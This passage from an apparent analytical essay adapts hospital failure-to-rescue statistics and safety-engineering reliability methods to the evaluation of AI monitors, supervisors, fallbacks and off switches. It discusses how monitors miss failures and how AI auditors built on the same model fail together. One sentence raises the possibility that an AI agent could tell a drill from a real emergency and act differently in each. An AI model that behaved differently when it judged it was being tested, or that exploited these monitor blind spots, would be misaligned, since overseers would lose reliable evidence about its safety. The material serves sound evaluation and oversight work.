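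Two of the exclusions would carry over well to AI. If an agent receives a database that is already corrupted, the complication was "present on admission", and the evaluator should separate that case from failures that arise during the run. The do-not-resuscitate rule would apply to a cheap test run that operators would rather let crash than save. CMS accepts only orders that were in place when the patient arrived, so a hospital can't remove a patient from the count by writing an order after the rescue has begun to fail. AI operators should likewise have to say in advance which runs they don't intend to save.

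### A fixed trigger and three rates

Several of these distortions arise because evaluators use the alarm to define what counts as a failure. They can avoid this by defining the triggering failure independently of the alarm, for example as the first error trace in an agent's log, a vehicle leaving its lane or a payment that matches no order. Engineers can then retune the alarm without changing the count of 20 serious failures.

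In a test, the evaluator can plant the failures and so know how many there were, though planted failures may be easier or harder to handle than real ones. When a system is in use, someone has to look for failures in runs where no alarm sounded. Checking a random sample of those runs would give an estimate of how many failures the monitor misses.

The other remedy is to report all three rates together, as the National Quality Forum submission suggests for hospitals. For an AI system, these are the share of runs with a triggering failure, the failure-to-rescue rate, and the share of all runs that end badly:

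| | Runs with a triggering failure | Failure-to-rescue rate | Runs that end badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original alarm | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| More sensitive alarm | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Before the bug fix | 10% | 14% | 1.4% |
| After the bug fix | 4% | 27.5% | 1.1% |

The last column shows that the sensitive alarm helped nobody and that the bug fix did some good, the reverse of what the failure-to-rescue rates suggest.

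An evaluator can also use the three rates to detect failures that the monitor missed. When the monitor misses eight of the ten disasters, it records failures in 1.2% of runs, and 17% of those end badly. Multiplying the two gives 0.2% of all runs, but 1% of runs actually end in disaster. The difference of 0.8% is the eight missed disasters. This check works only if the count of bad outcomes comes from a source other than the monitor. If the monitor supplies all three figures, the evaluator will see a bad outcome in 0.2% of runs and have no reason to suspect that any are missing.

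## Adjusting for how hard the cases were

Even with an accurate count, one rescue team can have a worse failure-to-rescue rate than another because its cases were harder. Statisticians call the distribution of cases by type and severity the case mix, and they try to adjust for it before comparing hospitals.

Failure to rescue seemed to need less adjustment than death rates do, because Silber's first study found that it depended less on how ill patients were on admission. But differences between patients still matter a good deal. In Australia, Assareh, Ou and colleagues (2014), in *Geographic Variation of Failure-to-Rescue in Public Acute Hospitals in New South Wales*, found that among patients who had a serious complication, 4.6% of those aged 18 to 34 died, compared with 19.5% of those aged 75 to 89.

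*Failure to rescue following anatomical lung resection* (Gómez-Hernández, Rivas and colleagues, 2023) examined both patient and hospital factors among 361 lung surgery patients in Spain who had major complications, 59 of whom died. The failure-to-rescue rate was 35.9% after the removal of a whole lung and 14% after smaller operations. It was 20.3% at hospitals that did fewer than 120 lung operations a year and 10.1% at busier ones. After adjustment, losing a whole lung and having surgery at a low-volume hospital each multiplied the odds of death by about 2.5, though both estimates are rough because there were only 59 deaths. A low-volume hospital that removed many whole lungs would have a high failure-to-rescue rate for both reasons, but only the part linked to its low volume would be the hospital's fault.

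### Expected and observed failures

The usual correction starts with a large set of past cases from many hospitals. Statisticians fit a formula to them that predicts each patient's risk of death from features such as age and type of operation. They then apply the formula to one hospital's patients and add up the risks. If four patients have risks of 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%, the expected number of deaths is

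0.05 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.60 = 1

If two of the four die, the hospital has twice as many deaths as expected. (A real comparison needs far more than four patients.)

AHRQ's *Quality Indicator Empirical Methods, v2025* (2025) turns this ratio back into a rate:

risk-adjusted rate = (observed ÷ expected) × average rate

Suppose 30 of a hospital's 100 patients with complications die, the formula predicted 40 deaths, and the average rate across all hospitals is 20%. The hospital's raw rate of 30% is worse than average, but its adjusted rate is (30 ÷ 40) × 20% = 15%, which is better than average.

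The expected number is the number an average hospital would have had with the same patients. The ratio therefore shows whether a hospital did better than average with its own cases, but two hospitals' ratios aren't strictly comparable if their patients differ. *On shrinkage and model extrapolation in the evaluation of clinical center performance* instead favours direct standardisation, which estimates how the entire patient population would have fared at each hospital. This involves some guesswork, because a hospital may never have treated certain kinds of patient. Evaluators of AI systems can often avoid this guesswork by testing every rescue mechanism on the same set of failures.

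### Why small units' rates move towards the average

According to *Ranking hospitals when performance and risk factors are correlated*, a main criticism of the plain ratio is that it doesn't allow enough for chance in small hospitals. If 100 identical teams each had ten cases and a true failure-to-rescue rate of 20%, about 11 teams would save everyone and about 12 would lose four or more. A league table would put the first group at the top and the second at the bottom, although all 100 teams are equally good.

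*The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* (Tu and Gilthorpe, 2007) examined the death rates of 152 English hospital trusts after a national newspaper had named the hospitals with the highest and lowest mortality. The rates varied more among small trusts than among large ones, as statistical theory predicts.

Shrinkage is the standard remedy. It replaces each unit's rate with a weighted average of its own rate and the overall rate:

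shrunken rate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

The weight w is close to 1 for a unit with many cases and close to 0 for a unit with few. More exactly, it is the variance of the true rates between units, divided by that variance plus the variance due to chance. Suppose the average rate is 20% and true rates typically differ from it by about five percentage points. A team that loses 3 of 10 cases gets a weight of about 0.14, so its estimated rate shrinks from 30% to 21%. A team that loses 300 of 1,000 gets a weight of 0.94, so its estimate only drops to about 29%.

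*Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome*, a study of sepsis care in German hospitals, reports that shrunken rates predict a hospital's future results better than unshrunken ones. This matters to people choosing a hospital because the published figures are always out of date.

Shrinkage can also hide bad units. *Differential Safety Between Top-Ranked Cancer Hospitals and Their Affiliates* warns that it generally makes low-volume hospitals look better than they are. This happens if small hospitals really are worse at rescue, as in the Spanish data, because shrinkage pulls their estimates towards the overall average. The effect can be large. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015), which Silber co-wrote, shows that Medicare's method put hospitals' heart attack death rates in a much narrower range than a direct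 estimate did.

Shrinkage would give a new fallback controller with ten emergencies on record a score close to the average for all controllers. That score is a sensible guess about how the controller will perform, but it is weak evidence that the controller is safe. An evaluator should publish the raw count next to the shrunken rate, so that readers can see how little the score depends on the controller's own record.

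### Differences between Swiss hospitals

*Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery* (Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek, 2026) applied both corrections to five years of Swiss records. Of 2.4 million surgical patients, 41,506 had one of the serious complications on AHRQ's current list, and 17.6% of those died in hospital. At the 61 hospitals with at least 100 such patients, the rate was 18.07%. It adjusted for age, sex, insurance, other illnesses, the type of complication and operation, emergency admission and transfer from another hospital.

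Large differences remained. The odds of death (deaths divided by survivals) were 0.56 times the average at the best hospital and 1.75 times at the worst, a 3.1-fold gap. For a patient with an 18% risk at an average hospital, that means a risk of about 11% at the best and 28% at the worst. But based on the researchers' estimate of the spread, the same patient's risk would be between 14% and 24% at about two-thirds of hospitals.

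Differences between hospitals accounted for only 3.4% of the variation in who died, but even a small increase in risk can cause many deaths among 39,360 patients. Schwappach and colleagues estimate that 1,045 of the 7,114 deaths were due to hospitals performing worse than average, and that two hospitals were responsible for 39% of these excess deaths.

Identifying the bad hospitals was much harder. The main analysis classed 14 as worse than expected and five as better. A second method, which compared observed with expected deaths without shrinking the rates, classed 17 as worse and 14 as better. Only 32 of the 61 hospitals stayed in the same class across three versions of the statistical model.

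The adjustment may also have missed how complex the cases at busier hospitals were. These hospitals did slightly worse, the opposite of what Ghaferi and colleagues found in the United States, possibly because the Swiss records didn't capture that complexity. The researchers acknowledge that they can't reliably separate leftover differences in case mix from differences in record-keeping and in care.

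### One supervisor, several kinds of failure

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, report rescue rates by type of failure, which is rare for AI. Their system, RoboHarness-Zero, uses a general-purpose AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to supervise a robot in a simulated kitchen. The robot's own control model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The supervisor checks the camera images at intervals. If the robot stalls or goes for the wrong object, the supervisor usually rewords the instruction first. After two physical failures on the same step, such as missed grasps, the supervisor can briefly move the robot itself before handing back control.

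The researchers ran 200 scenes with and without the supervisor, from identical starting states. Alone, the robot succeeded in 115 scenes and failed in 85. With the supervisor, it succeeded in 37 of those 85, a paired rescue rate of 43.5%. It also succeeded in 104 of the 115 scenes it had completed alone, but failed in the other 11. A later section covers interventions that spoil runs like these. The supervisor raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%.

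Some of those 37 rescues would have happened without a supervisor. As a control, Shen and colleagues repeated the original instruction to the robot every eight seconds of simulated time, with no model watching. The robot then succeeded in 17 of the 85 scenes it had failed before, 20 fewer than with the supervisor. In 23 of the supervisor's 37 rescues, the researchers saw the robot stall, the supervisor intervene and the robot complete the step where it had been stuck.

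The supervisor intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that the robot failed both with and without it, so few of the unsuccessful rescues failed for lack of a response. Of the four stages of a rescue, action was usually the one that failed. The test was also forgiving, because waiting for the supervisor's replies took up 87% of the running time, and a robot dealing with a pan fire couldn't wait that long.

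Before looking at the supervised results, the researchers classified the robot's 85 failures:

| What went wrong when the robot ran alone | Rescued | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the order of steps or its progress | 5 of 9 | 55.6% |
| Physical failure on a task it had completed in other trials | 22 of 40 | 55.0% |
| Unclear | 2 of 6 | 33.3% |
| Acted on the wrong object | 6 of 20 | 30.0% |
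| Physical failure on a task it had never been seen to complete alone | 2 of 10 | 20.0% |

Now imagine that two laboratories each test RoboHarness-Zero on 100 failures, all of them from the first and last rows. In the first laboratory, 80 are errors of order or progress and 20 are physical failures on tasks the robot has never completed. In the second, the proportions are reversed. The expected rescue rates are:

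- first laboratory: 0.8 × 55.6% + 0.2 × 20.0% = 48%
- second laboratory: 0.2 × 55.6% + 0.8 × 20.0% = 27%

The supervisor is the same in both, so the whole difference of 21 percentage points comes from the case mix.

Suppose the second laboratory then tries a rival supervisor on its 100 failures and rescues 33, leaving 67 unrescued. With this case mix, RoboHarness-Zero would have left 73 unrescued. The rival's ratio of observed to expected unrescued failures is 67/73, or 0.92. It therefore did slightly better on these cases than RoboHarness-Zero would have, even though it rescued fewer than the first laboratory's 48.

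The two rates in this example are imprecise because they are based on only 9 and 10 failures. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in six. The arithmetic would be the same with better estimates.

A rescue rate also depends on which system is in trouble. Shen and colleagues tried the same supervisor on 50 scenes with four other control models, all of which succeeded less often than Xiaomi's when running alone. It rescued 18 of their 141 failures, or 13%, compared with 6 of 20 for Xiaomi's model. The supervisor can tell a robot to pick up the peeler, but the robot usually has to manage the grasp itself. (The researchers had also developed RoboHarness-Zero using Xiaomi's model, which may have given it an advantage.)

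Here the most capable robot was the easiest to rescue. This is the opposite of the pattern described earlier, in which a careful agent fails only on hard tasks and so looks difficult to rescue. Evaluators can't assume the direction of the bias, so they have to measure the case mix.

### What to adjust for

Some predictors of a bad outcome are themselves results of poor rescue. Adjusting for them hides the fault that the evaluator is trying to measure, a mistake called over-adjustment.

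Suppose an AI agent starts deleting the wrong files. A quick monitor usually raises the alarm after a few deletions, while a slow one often raises it only after thousands. There are 100 such failures under each monitor, all identical at the start. Of the cases where the damage is still mild when the alarm sounds, 10% end badly, compared with 60% of those where it is already severe.

| | Quick monitor | Slow monitor |
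|---|---|---|
| Mild when the alarm sounds | 80 | 20 |
| Severe when the alarm sounds | 20 | 80 |
| Bad outcomes observed | 20 | 50 |
| Bad outcomes expected, given severity at the alarm | 20 | 50 |
| Bad outcomes expected, given severity at the start | 35 | 35 |

Adjusting for severity at the alarm makes both monitors appear to perform exactly as expected, which hides the 30 additional bad outcomes that the slow monitor failed to prevent. Adjusting for severity at the start instead gives observed-to-expected ratios of 0.57 for the quick monitor and 1.43 for the slow one.

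The first comparison is still useful because it shows that the response was equally good in both cases once the alarm had sounded, so the engineers should work on detection. It should not be presented as a measure of the whole rescue.

The Swiss study may over-adjust somewhat. One feature it adjusts for is the type of complication, and patients with shock or cardiac arrest had 5.8 times the odds of death of those with blood clots. But a patient can go into shock because staff were slow to notice an infection. A hospital where this happened often would be credited with harder cases, so the true gap between hospitals could be wider than 3.1-fold. Leaving out the type of complication would under-adjust. Patients transferred from other hospitals were more likely to have shock than other patients (35.9% compared with 31.3%), and some may have been deteriorating before the new hospital's staff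 saw them.

Dutch intensive care data show that the timing of measurements can change how severe cases appear. APACHE-IV, a common severity score, uses a patient's most abnormal readings from the first 24 hours in intensive care. Candel, Raven and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of treatment and clinical course during Emergency Department stay*, recalculated the scores of 1,398 patients after adding their emergency department readings. The median predicted risk of death rose from 10% to 13%, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.63 to 0.55, although the 188 observed deaths had not changed.

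Part of that change is automatic, since a longer period contains more extreme readings. But hospitals also differ in where they stabilise patients. If staff do it in the emergency department, the worst readings come too early to count, so the patients are scored as less sick than they were and the intensive care unit gets less credit for saving them.

For AI systems, the safest features to adjust for are those fixed before the triggering failure. They include the type of task, the agent's permissions, whether its actions can be undone, its past record on similar tasks and, for a vehicle, the speed and weather. The robot study shows that such features can be informative. On multi-step tasks, the supervisor rescued 17 of 29 failures when the task had appeared in the robot's training data, but only 15 of 43 when it hadn't.

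Intensive care researchers have already organised their data this way. *SAPS 3* (Metnitz, Moreno and colleagues, 2005) collected data on 19,577 patients in 307 intensive care units. It separated patients' health before admission, such as chronic illness, from the reason for admission and from their physical state within an hour of admission. An AI evaluator could similarly use logs to record the system's state at the triggering failure, before any delay in monitoring could make it worse.

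Whether to adjust for the type of error depends on whether the supervisor could have influenced it. In the robot study, the error labels came from runs without a supervisor, so the supervisor couldn't have influenced them. In everyday use, an operator who steps in early may change which errors occur, so the evaluator should adjust for features fixed before the run began instead.

An evaluator also shouldn't adjust for the rescuers' own resources, such as the number of remote operators on duty. That would compare understaffed companies only with each other, which doesn't help the people at risk from a runaway robot.

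Early features alone predict outcomes less well. Two failures on the same task can differ greatly in difficulty, and a team may have had the harder ones. In a test, the evaluator can solve this by giving every mechanism the same failures. In everyday use, some unfairness will remain, but that is better than counting the effects of slow detection as case difficulty.

The adjustment also depends on honest, consistent records of these features. Assareh and colleagues left out standard scores for patients' other illnesses because hospitals record them differently, which could make the adjustment misleading. A company that labels its own failures has an incentive to call them hard, since this raises the expected number of bad outcomes. The labels should come from an automatic rule, or from people who don't know how the rescue turned out. Even careful labellers can disagree. Shen and colleagues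 relabelled 44 failures from an earlier set and chose the same type for 38 of them.

Finally, the risk formula goes out of date. Metnitz and colleagues tested SAPS II, a formula then about a decade old, on their patients and found 8% more deaths than it predicted. The ratio of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0.86 in Central and Western Europe to 1.32 in Central and South America. Some of that range may reflect real differences in care, but the formula also fitted poorly within most regions. AI developers replace their models far more often than once a decade, and a new agent may easily handle a failure that last year's could not, so evaluators will have to re-estimate the expected failures with each new version.

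## How many trials are needed, and whether drills predict emergencies

Adjusting for difficulty requires a lot of cases, and many rescue mechanisms have hardly any. A company might have to shut down a misbehaving agent only twice a year. Safety engineers have the same problem with shutdown valves in chemical plants, which can sit idle for years. They test the valves regularly and use the results to calculate how often one would fail when needed.

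### Probability of failure on demand

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, define the probability of failure on demand as the average probability that a safety function can't respond when needed. This equals the share of time the function is unavailable. A faulty device looks the same as a working one while idle, so the fault can stay hidden until the next test or emergency.

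For a single device that engineers test at regular intervals, the standard formula is

probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × τ ÷ 2

Here λ is the rate at which dangerous hidden faults arise, and τ is the time between tests. A fault is about equally likely to arise at any point between two tests, so it stays hidden for half an interval on average. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component with two such faults per million hours and a yearly test. One year is 8,760 hours, so the formula gives 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0088, which means the component would fail in about one emergency in 114. Monthly tests would cut this to about one in 1,400.

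The formula assumes that faults arise at a constant rate, that tests find every fault, and that repairs take almost no time and leave the device as good as new. It also requires emergencies to be rare. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British workplace safety regulator HSE, limits it to devices that face at most one emergency a year and no more than two emergencies for every test.

A constant fault rate is a doubtful assumption for software. An off switch for an AI agent is more likely to stop working because somebody changed something, such as a password or the name of the process the switch is supposed to kill. Testing after every change therefore makes more sense than testing once a year.

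The assumption of perfect tests is doubtful even for valves. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call it "overly optimistic" for many applications, because a realistic test can require deliberately disrupting a working plant, which is often impractical or dangerous. SINTEF's *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010), a handbook from a Norwegian research institute, describes a valve that closes in every routine test but can't close against the high pressure of a real emergency. A gas detector might pass its test even though dirt blocks its main ports, because technicians feed the test gas through a special port.

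SINTEF adds the probability of such failures to the figure from the formula. If the device in the example would also fail in 1% of emergencies for a reason that no test reveals, the total is about 1.9%. Testing monthly instead of yearly would then lower the total only to about 1.1%. An off switch could have the same weakness if engineers test it only on an idle agent and never on one halfway through 10,000 payments.

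### What a clean record is worth

A mechanism that has never failed a trial may still have a failure rate well above zero. If it fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and 300 trials, this chance is 4.9%. It is even smaller for higher failure rates, so an evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

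By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate after n trials with no failures is about 3/n. The statistician Hanley published the rule in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. The rule works for more than about 30 trials. For ten trials with no failures, the exact limit is 26%, so a new fallback controller that handled its first ten emergencies without failing could still have a long-run failure rate of about one in four.

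To support a failure-rate limit of 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For a limit of 1%, 300 trials are enough if there are no failures, but one failure raises the requirement to about 470 and two raise it to about 630. A mechanism that meets the 1% limit can still fail the test by chance. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

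*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of the rule's limits gives an overly pessimistic result. Suppose an evaluator tests detection, decision, action and holding separately, 300 times each, with no failures. Adding the four limits gives 4% for the whole rescue, although all four failure rates are very unlikely to be as high as their limits. Running 300 trials of the complete rescue, from the triggering failure to the safe state, would be better. If all of them succeeded, the limit would be 1%, with a quarter as many tests.

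All of these figures depend on the trials being independent, and repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent. A backup driving system might always cope with a blocked road in daylight and never at night. If an evaluator ran the daylight scenario 300 times, the system would get a perfect record, which would be good evidence about blocked roads in daylight but almost none about emergencies in general.

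Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of runs in the same scenario. Ten scenarios with 30 runs each are equivalent to about 19 independent trials if r is 0.5, and to only ten if r is 1. With r at 0.5, seeing no failures in the 300 runs supports an upper limit of roughly 14% on the failure rate, instead of the 1% that 300 independent trials would support.

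A clean record can't show what r is, because every run came out the same. Running 300 different scenarios once each is safer, with the scenarios drawn from the kinds of failure the system is likely to have. Repeats still help measure how much luck affects the result in one scenario.

### One cause that disables both systems

Even 300 varied trials can mislead if the main system is healthy in all of them, because they will miss common-cause failures, in which one cause disables both the main system and its fallback. At Lac-Mégantic, the air brakes depended on the locomotive that caught fire, so they could have passed any number of tests with the engine running.

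Take a fallback controller that fails 1% of the time on its own, and suppose that a tenth of the main system's failures also disable it, perhaps because both use the same camera. When the main system fails, the probability that the fallback fails too is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109

The failure rate in real emergencies is about 11%, compared with 1% in trials with a healthy main system. The evaluator would expect three failures in 300 such trials and about 33 in 300 real emergencies.

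Cutting the fallback's own failure rate from 1% to 0.1% only brings the total down to 10.1%, while halving the share of common-cause failures brings it down to 6%, so the company should spend its money on a second camera. It should also check whether the logic that switches to the fallback depends on the failed computer, and whether a network fault that strands many cars at once could also overload the remote operators.

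Engineers describe the problem with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Lundteigen and Rausand work through a system of three identical components that needs two of them to work. Each has one hidden fault per million hours, and engineers test them once a year. With a beta factor of 10%, the probability of failure on demand is

(0.9 × 0.00876)² + 0.1 × 0.00876 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0005

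The first term covers separate failures of two components, and the second covers common causes, which account for about 87% of the total. One component alone would have a failure probability of 0.0044. Using three makes the system about nine times as reliable, but without common causes it would be 57 times as reliable.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the beta factor to AI systems that audit each other. It argues that they are in a worse position than programs written by different people, which may happen to contain similar mistakes, because two AI systems built on the same general-purpose model share a component from the start.

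### Backing up one AI model with another

A company may well want to use a second model to watch the first or take over from it, so it matters how often the two fail together. In a classic 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without talking to each other. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

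Programs written by AI have the same problem. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents and found that many failures coincided. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that a majority vote among five programs from different models gave less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

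The pattern also appears outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be worse backups for each other, though they also make fewer mistakes.

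More recent studies found similar results. On questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got an answer wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but often too few models chose it for it to win the vote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

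A rescue depends on the probability that the backup fails given that the main system has failed, which none of these figures quite measures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) comes closest. It reports on 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, one failed in 39.4% of missions and the other in 37.2%. Both failed in 36.3% of missions, compared with the roughly 15% expected if their failures had been independent. So when the agent with the higher failure rate failed, the other also failed about 92% of the time.

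Some of this overlap may arise because the second agent had to work with the first one's mistakes. But using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, so sharing a model was at least part of the cause. Using a model from a different company did not reduce it significantly further.

Using different models does little if they all rely on the same bad information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three AI reviewers that approve an action when at least two of them agree. When all three saw the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe action 97.3% of the time with one model and 96.8% with different models. With separate sources of evidence, the rate fell to 6.7%. The way faults spread was programmed into the simulation, so these rates illustrate the problem and don't measure how real models behave. A company that buys a monitor from another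 supplier should still check that the monitor doesn't rely on the same log as the agent, because a corrupted log could mislead both.

An evaluator can directly measure how often the backup repeats the main model's mistakes by testing it on cases the main model has already got wrong. The backup may catch random errors, or ones planted by engineers, much more easily. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

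### Emergency generators at nuclear plants

Some of the best evidence on whether tests predict real performance comes from the diesel generators that supply American nuclear plants when they lose outside power. More than 95% of the demands on them are tests. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, compared real losses of power between 2003 and 2022 with the failure rates expected from industry data, which come mostly from tests:

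| | Real use | Failures expected | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 597 demands | 1.3 | 0 |
| Taking up the load | 347 demands | 1.1 | 1 |
| Running after the first hour | 5,346 hours | 6.3 | 4 |

The generators did at least as well as the tests suggested. Wierman (2014) found in an earlier *Enhanced Component Performance Study* that they started more reliably in real emergencies than the industry average predicted, though the two comparisons probably share many events.

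Each row is weak evidence by itself. By the rule of three, no failures in 597 starts only shows that the failure rate is below about 0.5%, which is more than twice the 0.22% expected. Together, the rows contain five failures, compared with the 8.7 expected from the test failure rates. If the failures are independent, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of failures is about 10.5, or 1.2 times the prediction, so real emergencies can't have been much harder on these generators than tests were.

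This is encouraging for drills that closely resemble the emergency, as these do, since in both the engine has to start, take up a load and keep running. But the comparison leaves out generators that were already out of service. Idaho National Laboratory's *Emergency Diesel Generator Executive Summary*, which covers 1987 to 1993, attributes about 70% of the generators' unreliability to maintenance that was under way when a real demand came. The generators were out of service for maintenance about 3% of the time, compared with the 0.7% assumed in the safety rule on blackouts. Ma gives a more recent figure of 1.5%, which is still well above the combined chance of about 0.6% that a generator fails to start or take up the load.

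Operators don't test a generator while it is disassembled for maintenance, so tests can't show how often maintenance makes it unavailable in an emergency. Tests of AI fallbacks have the same gap, so an evaluator should also count emergencies that arise while the fallback is offline for an update.

Short monthly tests could also miss some faults. Idaho National Laboratory found that many leaks and loose parts appeared only after the engine had run for more than an hour. The plants also ran a much longer test every 18 months. A fallback controller that has to hold a system in a safe state overnight needs an overnight test as well.

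The industry average also hides some bad generators. Ma found that seven generators from two small manufacturers failed 63 times. At the average rate, they would have failed about 21 times. A company that combines the test results of several different off switches could overlook a bad one in the same way.

Unlike generators, people can tell a test from an emergency, and an AI agent might be able to, so an announced drill may provide little evidence of how either would behave in a real one.

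### Testing defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator gives the heart an electric shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. Doctors used to consider it essential to test the device while implanting it by setting off such a rhythm and checking that the shock stopped it. In the SIMPLE trial, Healey, Hohnloser and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 2,500 patients to have this test or not.

*Simple is better ICD defibrillation testing does not improve outcomes* reports that, over an average of 3.1 years, 104 patients in the tested group and 90 in the untested group either had a shock that failed to stop a dangerous rhythm or died of such a rhythm. The untested group's rate was 0.86 times the tested group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.14), so the trial can't rule out a small benefit from testing, but a large one is unlikely. The American College of Cardiology's *Shockless IMPLant Evaluation*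 (2015) notes that the devices had become much more reliable since doctors first adopted the test, so it would find fewer faults.

The trial measured whether testing and fixing the devices helped patients, so its result doesn't show that the test can't predict failures. The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, explains that doctors had to revise any system that failed the test. If doctors fixed a device that had failed and it then worked for years, the test would have been right, but the patient would count as a success. How much patients benefit also depends on how many devices were faulty before testing.

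Finding out how well the test predicts failures would have meant leaving faulty devices in patients. With AI systems, an evaluator can do the equivalent in a simulation by running the drill, leaving the mechanisms that fail it unrepaired, and then testing all the mechanisms in a separate set of realistic emergencies. If those that passed the drill do no better than those that failed, the drill has little value.

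## Interventions that spoil runs that would have succeeded

A rescue mechanism can pass every drill and still do more harm than good, because it may step in when the system was about to succeed. The paired rescue rate doesn't measure this harm, since it covers only runs that fail without the mechanism. The disruption rate does, by taking the runs that succeed without the mechanism and measuring what share of them fail with it. The kitchen robot's supervisor, for example, spoiled 11 runs that the robot had completed alone.

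### When intervening pays

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, gave AI agents the same tasks with and without a second model that could interrupt them. One agent, Qwen-3-8B, got these results on 100 questions:

| | Failed with interruptions | Succeeded with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Failed alone | 35 | 7 |
| Succeeded alone | 11 | 47 |

The interruptions rescued 7 of the 42 failures (17%) and spoiled 11 of the 58 successes (19%), so the agent's score fell from 58 to 54. In general,

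change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Here p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the paired rescue rate and d is the disruption rate. Intervention helps if p × r is greater than (1 − p) × d. Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p × (r + d) > d, so intervention pays when

p > d ÷ (r + d)

For these 100 questions, the threshold is 0.19 ÷ (0.167 + 0.19), or about 53%. The agent failed 42% of the time, so it did better without intervention.

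The threshold assumes that r and d stay the same when p changes. They may not, since harder tasks are likely to produce failures that are harder to rescue.

Luck inflates the disruption rate as well as the rescue rate. Picking the better of two uninterrupted runs would have raised this agent's success rate from an average of 57% to 68%. A second run would therefore turn out differently on about 22 questions in 100, and half of those changes would be from success to failure. So a mechanism that did nothing could appear to rescue 26% of failures and spoil 19% of successes, although the formula would correctly give it a net effect of zero. Vasudev and colleagues started each pair of runs from identical conditions, which may have removed some of this luck.

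### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The interrupting model, or critic, estimates the probability that the agent will fail. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled with the run's outcome. On new tasks it had an AUROC of 0.94, where guessing would score 0.5. This means that, given one random step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic would rate the step from the failing run as riskier 94% of the time.

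When the critic put the risk of failure above 60%, one of two interventions followed:

- rollback, which undid the agent's last action and let it try again;
- append, which let the action stand but added a warning that it might lead to failure.

The researchers tested three agents on three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions that require combining several facts, GAIA has tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web, and ALFWorld has household jobs in a simulated home. These are the average success rates:

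| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | Rollback | Append |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
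| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Rollback cost MiniMax 26 points on HotPotQA. Even if it rescued nothing, it must have spoiled at least 26 of every 64 runs that would have succeeded, or 41%. MiniMax often got stuck in a loop of interruptions and ran out of steps. The share of questions it never answered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. (The paper's pooled counts for MiniMax, 61 rescues and 62 disruptions, are hard to square with losses this large, so the success rates are the better guide.)

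Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. For example, Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo", when asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. After three interruptions it gave the answer in Chinese characters, which counted as wrong. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening during those first steps, which is sensible for questions like this one. Allowing interventions only after step 5 did slightly better than the ordinary critic on HotPotQA, but it eliminated Qwen's gain on ALFWorld.

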